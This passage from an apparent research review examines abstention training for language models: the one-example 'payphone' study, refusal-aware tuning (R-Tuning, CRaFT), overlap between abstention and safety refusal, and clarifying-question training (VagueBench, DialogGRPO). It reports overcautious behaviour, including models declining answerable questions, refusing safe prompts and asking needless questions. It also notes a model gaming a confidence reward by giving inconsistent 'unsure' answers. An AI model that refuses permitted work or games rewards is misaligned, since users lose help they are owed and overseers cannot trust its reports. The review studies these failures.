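| – trained on the payphone problem | 85.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 53.5% | 84.7% | 0.3% |
| – with the instruction | 69.6% | 82.6% | 0.6% |
| – trained on the payphone problem | 64.1% | 83.8% | 0.3% |

The 4B model gained 39 points on unanswerable questions but lost 3.5 points of accuracy on answerable ones. That loss is about 12 questions, and the model falsely abstained on about 11, so over-abstention probably accounts for most of it. The student also abstained more often than its teacher had with the instruction, apparently because it was trained repeatedly on one problem.

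The 1.7B model gained less and finished below the level it reached with the instruction alone. Its overall accuracy peaked at 80.4% after four updates and ended at 73.1%. Li and Gu attribute the decline to growing caution, but the final false-abstention rate was only 0.3%. The model more likely lost some of the correct abstentions it had gained.

The payphone problem also did unusually well. It gave an overall accuracy of 86.6% on the 4B model, compared with 82.8% for the mixed set of 1,120 problems. Four other unanswerable maths problems, which Li and Gu chose from the top and middle of a ranking, gave 82% to 84%. A single problem can therefore match the larger set, but whether it does better depends on the problem.

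### Which examples taught the model to abstain

To find out what made the payphone problem work, Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B on other single examples in the same way.

| Training example | Correct abstention | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Payphone problem, opening rate missing | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| Payphone problem, opening rate given | 45.8% | 0.0% |
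| Solvable arithmetic problem about apples | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| Solvable algebra problem | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Five underspecified questions without maths (average) | 76.7% | 5.4% |
| Solvable question about a policy | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| Request to answer "a general question" | 76.2% | 0.6% |
| "Unanswerable" problem about bags of coins | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| "Unanswerable" problem about a triangle | 47.3% | 0.0% |

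The answerable version of the payphone problem adds one sentence giving the opening rate as $0.25, which makes the cost of the call $8. Training on this version gave no gain, so the arithmetic and the wording of the rest of the problem cannot explain the effect. However, training on the apple problem raised abstention by 14 points even though that problem has no missing information. The paper's conclusion omits this exception. The instruction to the teacher probably changes the teacher's reasoning slightly even on some solvable problems, and the student may have learned from those changes.

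The five questions without maths contain no numbers. In the most effective one, the model has to identify which option someone picked by an unstated rule. Training on it raised abstention to 81.7%. Missing information was evidently enough to produce most of the gain, whatever the subject. The request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, worked nearly as well as the average of the five and hardly increased false abstention.

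Li and Gu also looked for a way to identify useful examples before training. They ranked 599 supposedly unanswerable problems by their loss at the start of training, then trained separate models on two problems each from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. The two at the bottom, about the coins and the triangle, taught the model almost nothing. Li and Gu describe them as intricate puzzles on which even the teacher hesitates to abstain.

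A simpler explanation is that both problems have answers. In the triangle problem, the other two angles are two and three times the smallest. The angles of a triangle add up to 180°, so they must be 30°, 60° and 90°, whether or not the problem states the sum. In the coin problem, someone finds a bag of 53 coins and can then divide all their coins, more than 200, equally among eight bags. The smallest possible total is 208, so they had at least 155 coins before. Deleting a sentence from the original coin problem changed the answer but left the problem solvable. The teacher had no reason to abstain on either problem, so there was no abstention for the student to learn from.

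The ranking helps exclude such examples but does not identify the best ones. The payphone problem ranked 541st of 599, far below four problems that worked less well.

### Whether the change is general

Li and Gu conclude that the training changed a general tendency to commit to an answer and left detection as it was. After training, the model answered 4.5% of the problems it recognized as flawed, down from 42.7%. A probe fitted to the original model worked almost as well on the trained one, with an average AUROC of 0.955 compared with 0.957 before. But the researchers built and tested this probe only on maths problems, so it doesn't measure detection in other subjects.

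The reasoning also improved slightly after training, identifying the flaw in 356 of the 404 unanswerable questions, up from 316. The model correctly abstained on about 158 more questions than before, and the drop in overrides from 135 to 16 accounts for 119 of these. The remaining quarter seems to come from questions whose flaws the reasoning had not clearly stated before training.

The evidence that the change applies across domains comes from a small part of the test. Only 79 of the 404 unanswerable questions were from outside maths, 39 from history and 40 from graduate-level science. On the science questions, abstention nearly tripled, to 72.5%, without an instruction in the prompt. This is real transfer to new subjects. However, the model trained on the payphone problem scored only 59% on answerable and unanswerable science questions together, compared with an average of 64% after training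 on the questions without maths and 70% after training on the empty request.

Models also needed little new skill to detect missing information in the new subjects, because the reason for abstaining was still that the question left out something needed to answer it. Without knowing any physics, a model can tell that "What is its oscillation frequency?" leaves out what "its" refers to, just as it can tell that the payphone problem lacks a rate.

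The experiment did not test false premises, such as the earlier question that assumes prednisone is an antibiotic. If the teacher can't identify the error, both copies will give similar answers and the loss will be small. If it can, training on such a question might work, but that wouldn't show that a model can learn to correct false premises by training on a payphone problem. Lavi and colleagues found weak transfer from missing answers to false premises, which gives some reason to doubt that the payphone training would carry over.

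The evidence on gaps in a model's own knowledge is indirect and not encouraging. Li and Gu report that longer training increased false abstention on difficult science questions, where not knowing the answer resembles missing a premise. The training may therefore make a model more hesitant when it is unsure, but to be useful, abstention would have to separate the hard questions the model can answer from those it can't. They also acknowledge that the method needs a teacher that already responds to the instruction, and that catching factual errors the teacher misses would require a stronger teacher or a way to look up facts.

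A direct test would ask a model complete, sound questions about obscure facts before and after training on the payphone problem. If the training had taught the model to recognize the limits of its knowledge, it would abstain more afterward, mainly on the questions it had first got wrong. Probes predicted when a model needed a tool, which suggests that its activations contain some of the information it would need to recognize those limits. No one has yet tested whether learning to act on a missing rate also teaches a model to act on that information.

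## When abstention spreads to answerable questions and mixes with safety refusal

Training on a problem with a missing rate may not teach a model the limits of its own knowledge. A more direct method, *refusal-aware tuning*, is to find questions the model gets wrong and train it to decline them. Models trained this way decline more questions they can't answer, but they also decline many they can answer. The training can also make them refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

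### How refusal-aware tuning works

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that later work usually takes as its baseline. The model first answers every training question once. The researchers then add a label after the correct answer in the training data, "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. SFT on this data trains the model to give an answer and a statement of confidence. A simpler variant uses "I don't know" in place of the answer for questions the model got wrong. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies this variant to models that look up documents before answering.

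Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer. After R-Tuning, the models declined to answer 87–99% of them, compared with 1–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. They concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task. But this test had no answerable questions, so it could not show whether the models were simply refusing everything.

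On answerable questions in subjects outside the training data, R-Tuning had higher average precision than ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. Average precision measures only how consistently a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, so it does not show how often the model abstained needlessly.

### Conflicting and outdated labels

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier experiment in which refusal-aware tuning cut a model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. They attribute this over-abstention to two faults in the training labels.

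The first is that similar questions get opposite labels. A model may know who wrote *Emma* but not who wrote *Evelina*. The two questions look almost the same and probably produce similar activations, but the model is trained to answer one and decline the other. Zhu and colleagues found many pairs in which one question was labeled "I don't know" and the other had an ordinary answer, yet their activations had a cosine similarity above 0.97. A model that can't tell two such questions apart may learn to decline both.

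The second fault is that labels go out of date, because researchers label the questions before training and training changes what the model can answer. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. They then checked 5,175 multiple-choice questions from MMLU on which the model had originally given the correct option a probability below one half. That probability rose on 69% of them, although the model had not been trained to decline or to answer these questions in a new way. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, only 12–23% improved. Even a tiny rise counted, so outdated labels probably explain less of the over-abstention than the 69% suggests, especially on open questions.

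The ratio of training examples may matter as much as either fault. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer in all their refusal-aware runs. This ratio favors declining whenever the model can't tell known questions from unknown ones.

### Repairs and their cost

Zhu and colleagues' fix, CRaFT, first removes the "unknown" questions on which the model improved during the trial fine-tuning. It then keeps the known questions the model is most certain about and the unknown ones it is least certain about, so that fewer similar questions have opposite labels.

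CRaFT mostly reduced wrong answers by making the models decline more. Compared with ordinary refusal-aware tuning, it gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones in seven of eight comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, wrong answers fell from 22% to 10% and correct answers from 64% to 53%, while refusals rose from about 15% to 37%. Zhu and colleagues count this as an improvement because their score works out as

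share correct − share wrong × (original share correct ÷ original share wrong).

The original model gave about twice as many correct answers as wrong ones, so avoiding one wrong answer is worth losing two correct ones. A user who mainly wants answers might prefer the uncorrected method.

An and Xu avoid outdated labels by measuring the model's confidence during training. Their method samples ten answers to each question and groups those with the same meaning. The model earns a reward for labeling its answer "sure" when at least five of the ten agree with it, or "unsure" when fewer do. It also earns a reward for correct answers. When An and Xu removed the correctness reward, the model abstained on almost every question, because it could earn the confidence reward by giving inconsistent answers and labeling them all "unsure".

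The rates below for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are estimates based on the paper's accuracy and F1 scores. As before, "known" questions are those the original model answered correctly. The estimates assume that the model learned no new answers during training. If it did learn some, the false-abstention rates would be somewhat higher.

| Test | R-Tuning: abstention on unknown / known questions | An and Xu's method: unknown / known |
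|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% / 51% | 50% / 5% |
| Google Search questions | 75% / 56% | 68% / 34% |
| Science exams | 81% / 71% | 46% / 14% |

On new questions from its training dataset, R-Tuning also abstained on about three quarters of the unknown questions, but its false-abstention rate there was at most about 25%. The tendency to abstain therefore carried over to the other datasets much better than the ability to tell when to abstain. An and Xu's method abstained less on both kinds of question, but the difference between the two rates grew on all three tests, so it did more than make the model answer more often. Reward-based training doesn't always prevent over-abstention, though, and refusal rates can also rise during reinforcement learning, as a later section on search agents describes.

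### Safe questions that sound dangerous

Safety training can cause a problem similar to over-abstention. A model trained to refuse "How do I shoot someone?" may also refuse "Where can I shoot a good photo?" XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) measures this with safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, alongside unsafe prompts for contrast. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts corresponds to abstention recall, and the refusal rate on safe prompts corresponds to the false-abstention rate. A model that reacts only to the word "shoot" will do badly on one of these measures.

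XSTest counts a refusal of a safe prompt whatever the reason, so it can detect when training a model to say "I don't know" has made it refuse ordinary requests. It does not measure how well a model separates questions it can answer from those it can't. A model could answer every safe prompt in the test and still decline half the history questions it could answer correctly.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used XSTest to study the stock phrases in safety training, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." They trained models with no earlier instruction training on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. The requests were the same in every condition, but the responses contained the stock phrase, an explanation of the danger, or both.

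| Training response to harmful requests | Safe XSTest prompts not fully answered (Llama-3.1-8B / Mistral-7B) | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered (Llama-3.1-8B / Mistral-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and explanation | 61% / 51% | 2% / 1% |
| Stock phrase only | 52% / 44% | 3% / 5% |
| Explanation only | 29% / 25% | 2% / 4% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 20% / 17% | 4% / 6% |

Removing the stock phrase roughly halved false refusals but slightly reduced safety. Adding an explanation to the phrase did not help. Kim and Kim argue that the same opening appears with so many harmful requests that the model learns to associate it with their surface wording. An explanation such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" fits only certain requests, so the model has to use the request's content to produce it.

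Kim and Kim did not train models to admit ignorance, but "I don't know" is also a short phrase that fits any question. This could be one reason refusals spread to questions the model can answer after refusal-aware tuning.

### Training both kinds of refusal in different orders

Son and colleagues trained three models to decline both questions beyond their knowledge and harmful requests. They used CRaFT for the first kind of refusal and FalseReject for the second. FalseReject trains models to refuse unsafe requests and to answer safe ones that look similar. Son and colleagues tried each kind of training alone, both in sequence, and a mixture of the two datasets. Each cell gives the results for Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order.

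| Training | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy (school maths) | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 63 / 69 / 71% | 66 / 63 / 48% | 63 / 45 / 68% | 17 / 25 / 12% | 26 / 35 / 83% |
| Knowledge only | 66 / 71 / 65% | 42 / 37 / 45% | 52 / 44 / 53% | 40 / 45 / 37% | 60 / 55 / 69% |
| Safety only | 57 / 67 / 57% | 50 / 71 / 51% | 49 / 39 / 45% | 32 / 40 / 42% | 12 / 20 / 80% |
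| Knowledge, then safety | 62 / 70 / 70% | 67 / 70 / 52% | 57 / 45 / 67% | 30 / 44 / 24% | 15 / 18 / 32% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 47 / 61 / 60% | 35 / 60 / 45% | 42 / 41 / 44% | 50 / 44 / 45% | 75 / 66 / 84% |
| Both mixed together | 55 / 64 / 62% | 52 / 62 / 46% | 38 / 40 / 43% | 48 / 41 / 41% | 16 / 22 / 36% |

When knowledge training came first, the models kept nearly all their general ability, and most of the new refusals on TriviaQA replaced wrong answers. Gemma's wrong answers fell from 20% to 9%, while its correct answers fell by less than a percentage point. When safety training came first, Llama lost 16 points on MMLU, 30 on school maths and 21 on TriviaQA. It also refused three quarters of the safe XSTest prompts.

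Son and colleagues suggest that when safety training comes first, it suppresses responses in general before the model has learned to be selective about what it knows. Another explanation is that the last stage has the most influence. FalseReject includes practice in answering safe requests, so it corrects the excess caution from the knowledge stage when it comes last, but if the knowledge stage follows it, that caution returns. This would explain much of the XSTest result, but not why Llama's MMLU score fell to 47%, lower than after either kind of training alone. The paper reports one result for each condition, so it is unclear how much these numbers would vary if the training were repeated.

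The rows for models trained on only one kind of refusal show most clearly whether it affects the other. Knowledge training, which was meant to teach models to decline questions they could not answer, more than doubled Llama's refusals of safe XSTest prompts and raised Qwen's by 20 points. Gemma's refusals fell, but they had started so high that they had little room to rise. Safety training also raised refusals on TriviaQA, by about 15 points in Llama and Qwen and by 30 in Gemma. Lost knowledge alone does not explain this increase, because models that had only forgotten facts would have given more wrong answers, and none of the three did.

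The effect on harmful requests is harder to judge. In the same paper, the original Llama refused all the unsafe XSTest prompts but only 21% of AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions. This difference suggests a problem with the scoring of AdvBench, so the large gains reported on it may not be real.

### How much the two refusals overlap inside a model

If both kinds of refusal use the same internal signal, training one would likely change the other. Son and colleagues tested for a shared signal with 213 of their matched prompt pairs, each containing one prompt about something invented and one unsafe prompt. They gave each prompt a similar version that the model should answer, then computed a direction for each kind of refusal from the difference between the original prompts and their answerable versions.

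At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the three original models and their trained versions, so the overlap was large even before the extra training. A probe trained on the safety prompts classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, while one trained on the knowledge prompts classified only 58–63% of the safety prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The two signals diverged in the last layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model first computes the decision to refuse and then the reason for it.

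The way the researchers built the prompts may have increased the overlap. They gave a worked example to the model that wrote the answerable versions. In it, the two prompts to be refused are requests for the phone numbers of a fictional character and a private neighbor, and the answerable versions are requests for the numbers of a library and a building's management office. Both comparisons therefore also contrast a person with an institution, which would make the directions similar even if the refusals had nothing in common. A check with 125 prompts based on XSTest gave a cosine of 0.76 in a newer Qwen model, which makes it less likely that such details explain the whole result. The researchers also kept only prompts that all six models refused or answered as intended, so part of the shared direction may reflect that the next words will be a refusal.

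*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B. The study computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about invented things and harmful requests, using different templates for each. The direction for invented things had a cosine of 0.19 with the one for harmful requests and 0.16 with the one for ambiguity, and the cosine between ambiguity and harmful requests was 0.09. Random pairs of directions in this model typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but larger than chance. However, the study took each direction from the layer where it had the most effect, and comparing directions from different layers may lower the cosine. Steering with the ambiguity direction affected abstention on invented things but not safety refusal, while steering with either of the other two affected all three behaviors.

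The cosine thus depends heavily on the prompts and layers that researchers compare, so no single value can establish how closely abstention and safety refusal are related. Du and Hu's average was also below 0.1.

### A direction that also affects small talk

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for a direction common to three reasons for abstaining: a passage that lacks the answer, an unsolvable maths problem and a false premise. They computed one direction for each reason in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, so the directions were related but far from identical.

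The researchers extracted what the directions had in common using singular value decomposition, which finds the single direction along which a set of directions extends furthest. This shared direction accounted for 55–67% of their total squared length, compared with the 33% expected if the three directions were at right angles to one another. The shared direction was only partly aligned with the safety-refusal direction, with cosines from 0.25 in Llama to 0.68 in Gemma.

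Adding the shared direction to the models' activations made them abstain on 88–93% of the TriviaQA questions they had previously answered. These abstentions were worded differently from safety refusals. For example, Llama was asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. With the abstention direction added, it replied that there was no record of any such person, while with the safety direction it said that it couldn't provide information on that.

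The abstention direction also affected ordinary conversation, where there was no reason to abstain. On 50 everyday opening lines per model, the judge classified 8–14% of replies as abstentions without steering and 64–90% with it. Llama normally gave a friendly answer to "Hey man, what's up?", but with the direction added it replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect, with abstention rates of 4–10%. Qwen's rate of 64%, the lowest under steering, understates the change because 13 of its 50 replies were unusable and counted as not abstaining. Among its usable replies, the rate was 86%.

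Weakening the tendency to abstain also made the models less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

### One tendency to withhold or separate mechanisms

The small-talk result suggests that the shared direction partly represents a general tendency to withhold a response, whatever the reason. The training results also suggest this, since knowledge training led two models to refuse more safe requests and safety training led all three to decline more factual questions. If so, refusal-aware tuning strengthens declining in general more than declining for a specific reason.

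But steering tests what a direction can do much better than it tests what the direction normally does. Lim and colleagues chose a strength that made the models abstain on nearly all answerable questions. Steering that strong might well affect small talk even if the direction were normally active only when information was missing. They acknowledge that their experiment does not settle whether the direction is specific to abstention or related to withholding in general.

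Several results suggest that abstention and safety refusal rely on separate mechanisms. The two directions produce different explanations, their overlap is small in some models, and a probe for unknown things barely detects unsafe requests. Li and Gu also found that training on the payphone problem changed abstention without disturbing safety refusal.

The evidence best fits a combination of the two readings. Models seem to detect missing knowledge and danger separately, at least in part, but both signals feed into a partly shared tendency to decline. Rewarding the same short refusal in many situations, or training a model to imitate it, can strengthen this shared tendency, so that the model declines even when neither signal warrants it. Training that ties each refusal to a specific reason should cause less of this. Kim and Kim's results support that prediction for safety refusals, but they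 did not test whether training a model to explain what it doesn't know would also keep it from declining questions it can answer.

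## Training models to ask clarifying questions and testing them on unfamiliar tasks

A model can abstain with the same reply in any subject, but a clarifying question has to fit the task. The model must decide whether to ask, what to ask, and when to stop asking and answer. Training can improve one of these decisions without improving the others, and a score that counts how often a model asks measures only the first decision.

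*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "recommend a laptop" without stating a budget or a use. Suppose a model learns from many such requests that it helps to ask about the budget. A programmer then asks it for a function that saves a user's settings. The model needs to know what the rest of the program will pass to the function and what the program expects back. If it asks about the budget, or more plausibly about "any preferences", it has transferred the decision to ask without learning which question to ask here. The programmer says there are no preferences, and the model writes a function that doesn't fit the program.

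Models seem particularly weak at choosing what to ask, and better at using the answers to good questions. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) had 14 models question a simulated shopper and then pick the intended product from 15 candidates. On a set of five products, the median model was right about 25% of the time, while people doing the same task were right 48% of the time. When the models read the people's conversations instead of their own, their median rose to 49.5%.

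When a model stopped asking questions hardly depended on the task. In shopping, coding and professional work, GPT-5.4 stopped after one or two turns and Qwen3.5-9B after six to nine. Dai and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on shopping requests, which raised its share of correct choices on new shopping requests from 15.2% to 23.6%. They did not test the trained model on coding or professional work, and they describe transfer to those tasks as an open question.

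### How VagueBench hides information

To score a model's clarifying questions, researchers need to know what information is missing from the request. For their test, *VagueBench*, Zhang and colleagues started with over 100,000 queries that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant. They kept 4,930 that an assistant could answer without a follow-up question. On average, each contained 1.4 goals, such as getting a summary, and 4.6 details, such as the summary's length.

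A language model then wrote two vague versions of each query. For example, one original query asks for a summary of an article in five bullet points that focus on the economic implications. Its first version hides only the goal by replacing "summarize" with "work on". Its second also removes details, which leaves "Help me work on this article". On average, the first versions keep 77% of the original information and the second versions keep 19%.

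Another model, GLM-5.1, plays the user. It has the complete query and a list of the hidden items, and it reveals an item only if the tested model's question matches that item. It answers irrelevant questions with replies such as "you decide for me". The conversation ends after ten turns, or earlier if the tested model answers the query or recovers every hidden item.

Zhang and colleagues report how often the model's first reply is a question and how many hidden items it recovers per question. They also score the final answer against the full list of goals and details. This *coverage score*, an F1 from 0 to 1, falls if the answer omits items or adds unsupported ones.

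### How DialogGRPO rewards each question

A reward at the end of a conversation does not show which question helped. *DialogGRPO*, the training method in the same paper, therefore scores questions one at a time, using conversations that the researchers prepare in advance. At each point in a conversation, GLM-5.1 proposes several questions, this time with access to the hidden items, and the simulated user answers each one. If a question reveals something new, the conversation continues from that answer, and GLM-5.1 proposes another set of questions.

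The reward for a question is

*R* = *Q* + *α* min(*n*, *m*).

Here *n* is the number of new items the question reveals, *m* caps how many count, and *α* sets their weight. *Q* is the average score across several ways the conversation could continue, where each score is the final coverage minus a small penalty for every question. Without *Q*, final coverage fell by 0.06 to 0.07 because the model favored immediate gains that led to worse answers.

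As in GRPO, the method normalizes the rewards within each group, which gives every question a score, *A*. The model then learns to imitate each question with a weight of *e*^(*A*/*β*), where *β* controls how much the scores matter. Suppose four questions about the laptop have rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The best might cover both budget and use, and the worst might be about a favorite color the user never had in mind. Their normalized scores are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. With *β* at 1, the weights are about 4.1, 1, 1 and 0.24, so the best question counts about 17 times as much as the worst.

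Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from copying GLM-5.1. But every weight is positive, so the model still learns to imitate GLM-5.1's questions, some much more strongly than others.

### Results on VagueBench

Seven models without this training, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question on fewer than 11% of the vague queries. The table shows the results of different methods for Qwen3.5-27B on 250 held-out queries in each version. Each cell gives the share of queries on which the model asked a question, followed by its coverage score.

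| | Goal hidden | Goal and details hidden | Complete query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.6% / 0.49 | 2.0% / 0.38 | 1.6% / 0.58 |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% / 0.52 | 47.2% / 0.50 | 42.8% / 0.59 |
| SFT on the best conversations | 82.0% / 0.60 | 85.6% / 0.63 | 6.4% / 0.71 |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% / 0.64 | 91.2% / 0.67 | 5.2% / 0.74 |

The prompt made the model ask clarifying questions about as often on complete queries as on vague ones. Both kinds of training taught it to distinguish the two. After DialogGRPO, it asked on only 13 of the 250 complete queries, up from four.

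According to the paper's abstract, the trained model elicits missing information on over 88% of vague queries, but this figure is only the share of queries on which it asked a question. Each question recovered an average of 0.76 hidden items when the goal was hidden and 0.87 when details were hidden too. Queries with both hidden have about five hidden items on average, so at that rate the model would need five or six questions to recover them all.

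Only part of the rise in coverage comes from asking questions. The score rose by 0.16 even on complete queries, where there was almost nothing to ask, so training also changed how the model wrote its answers. That change could account for the entire gain of 0.15 on queries with a hidden goal and about half the gain of 0.29 on the vaguest ones.

### Results on two unfamiliar datasets

Zhang and colleagues then tested two trained models on datasets that neither model had seen in training. MultiWOZ 2.4 consists of conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel or finding a restaurant. AmbigQA contains factual questions, some with several valid interpretations.

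| | MultiWOZ 2.4: tasks completed | AmbigQA: asked on ambiguous questions | AmbigQA: F1 for deciding to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, before → after | 11.4% → 24.7% | 1.1% → 16.3% | 2.1% → 26.3% |
| Gemma3-27B, before → after | 15.1% → 17.8% | 1.1% → 34.4% | 2.2% → 44.7% |
| GPT-5.4, no such training | 39.9% | 5.1% | 9.6% |
| GLM-5, no such training | 23.8% | 0.9% | 1.9% |

The trained models were still somewhat willing to ask clarifying questions on AmbigQA, but far less than on VagueBench. Their two AmbigQA scores imply that about a third of their questions concerned unambiguous queries. If about half the dataset is ambiguous, Qwen asked needlessly on about 8% of the unambiguous queries and Gemma on about 20%, so both were only about twice as likely to ask when a query was ambiguous as when it was not.

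Models don't always need to ask for clarification on questions that AmbigQA labels ambiguous. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) points out that one of these questions is about who took control of the Italian government in 1922. A model can answer both "Benito Mussolini" and "the Fascists" in the same reply, without asking the user which they meant.

The results on MultiWOZ are harder to attribute to asking, because a model also has to carry out the booking correctly. It is also an easy test of what to ask, since a question about budget is as useful for a hotel as for a laptop. Neither dataset involves anything like the interface question, and only about 6% of the original VagueBench queries were requests to create something or carry out a task.

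### What other experiments held out

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in the other direction, from coding to questions about a passage. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in conversations with a user simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The reward for each reply was the average score of the conversations that followed from it. The score combined task success with a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

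They then tested the version trained on coding help on Abg-CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, but it also failed to answer directly on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The decision to ask carried over to a new task and dataset, but the error rate on clear questions rose about half as much as the rate of asking on ambiguous ones. The test did not score what the model asked, so it can't show whether the model adapted its questions from programming to passages.

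In a later comparison on VagueBench, the publicly released CollabLLM model asked a clarifying question on 3.2% of queries with a hidden goal and 4.4% of the vaguest ones. The same Llama model trained with DialogGRPO asked on 76.6% and 82.0%. DialogGRPO had an advantage because its training used the same kind of query and the same simulated user as the test. Even so, CollabLLM's large gain on one unfamiliar dataset nearly disappeared on another.

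In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and medical questions with important details removed. Their test, *AskBench*, covers both subjects and adds graduate-level science and general reasoning, which were not in the training data. On questions with missing details, accuracy across the four subjects rose from 33% to 62%, and the share of conversations in which the model obtained every missing detail before answering rose from 21% to 68%. The paper reports gains in the unfamiliar subjects too. On QuestBench-Math, a dataset that was new to the model but in a familiar subject, accuracy rose from 32% to 54%.

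Zhao and colleagues also trained a separate model to correct false premises. On questions with missing details, it was as accurate as the model trained on such questions and obtained all the details more often, in 81% of conversations. This looks like transfer from one reason for not answering to another. Earlier work on models' activations had found this kind of transfer to be weak. But the model also asked at least one unnecessary question in 14% of these conversations, compared with 3% for the model trained on missing details, so a general habit of asking may explain part of the result.

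*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers the least evidence of transfer, because all its tests came from one collection of professional writing tasks. The researchers hid each task's recommended procedure and required format, and rewarded the model for questions that drew on the hidden text. The average score of the finished documents rose from 0.50 to 0.65. Scores rose from 0.65 to 0.83 in social science and from 0.45 to 0.71 in the humanities, but only from 0.48 to 0.53 in technology, the field closest to the interface example. SFT on invented conversations lowered the average to 0.46.

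| Training | What was new in the test | Asked when needed | Asked when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, assistant queries (Qwen) | Dataset and task type (AmbigQA) | 1% → 16% | About 8% after training (estimate) |
| Wu and colleagues, coding | Dataset and task type (Abg-CoQA) | 16% → 53% | 10% → 28% |
| Wu and colleagues, released model | Dataset, task type and simulated user (VagueBench) | 1% → 3–4% | Not reported |
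| Zhao and colleagues, maths and medicine | Dataset and task type (IN3, requests to agents) | 65% → 94% | 0% → 38% |
| Huang and colleagues, professional writing | No new dataset, task type or simulated user | Not measured | Not measured |

### Training that leads to over-asking

The reward that Zhao and colleagues used could explain the needless questions on IN3. Before the last turn, a question about all the missing details earned 1, a question about some of them earned 0.8, a question about none of them lost 0.8, and an answer lost 2. Every training query had something missing or wrong, so training never rewarded an immediate answer.

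The size of the effect is less certain. All the published percentages for IN3 are multiples of 1/17 for vague requests and 1/8 for clear ones, so the test probably contained only 17 vague and 8 clear requests. If so, the drop in direct answers from 100% to 62.5% is a difference of three clear requests. A second model, trained on false premises, showed an effect in the same direction, asking questions about half of the clear requests.

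He and colleagues found that the choice of clear examples in training makes a large difference. They trained a model with about 3 billion parameters to recognize ambiguous questions in conversations, with or without documents. Some of the clear examples only looked ambiguous. In one, the assistant has just explained what bots are and the user asks, "What are their capabilities?" The model correctly classified 87% of such questions as clear. When the researchers removed these examples from training, that figure fell to 35%, while detection of ambiguous questions rose from 85% to 97%.

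The better-trained version was about as accurate in two new subjects, banking (92.6%) and telecommunications (90.2%), as in the subjects it had trained on (92.4%). This is good evidence that the decision to ask can transfer across subjects. However, the researchers built the ambiguous and misleadingly clear examples for the new subjects with the same procedure as before, and the model had to ask only one question per conversation.

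VagueBench has no queries that are both short and clear. Its complete queries are detailed requests from real people, while its vaguest are phrases of about 5 to 10 tokens, rewritten by a language model. A model could do well by asking for clarification whenever a query is short, even though a short query such as "What is the capital of France?" can be complete. The low rate of needless questions on VagueBench may therefore not predict the rate on other short queries, and the higher estimates on AmbigQA are consistent with this.

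Zhang and colleagues instead argue that the rate is low because comparing questions discourages asking when none of the questions would help. This is probably not the main reason, since SFT, which doesn't compare questions, also kept the rate fairly low, at 6.4%. Also, if all the questions in a group earn the same reward, each gets a weight of 1, and the model still learns to imitate them.

### Dependence on the simulated user and the grader

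In the VagueBench experiments, GLM-5.1 wrote the training questions and simulated the user. A model trained this way may partly learn which wordings get a reply from GLM-5.1. The simulated user also always cooperates and never changes its mind, so Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as a likely upper bound.

The test also assumes that the user wants every hidden item settled. Two human checkers agreed that 96–100% of a sample of vague queries called for a question, but they saw the complete query beside each vague one. Someone who saw only "Palo Alto Japanese food" might reasonably reply with a list of restaurants.

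Training with a simulated user that has more information than a real user would can reward odd questions. In the writing experiment, the simulated user had the expert procedure for each task. When the task was to plan maths lessons for a Year 2 class, the trained model asked the user how to create a flexible framework for the lesson plan, which a real teacher would expect the assistant to help with. Huang and colleagues present this as a good question, and three human annotators preferred the trained model's questions to those of OpenAI's o3-mini in 62% of 30 comparisons. But the researchers had told the annotators to judge how inspiring a question would be in a brainstorming session, not whether the user could answer it.

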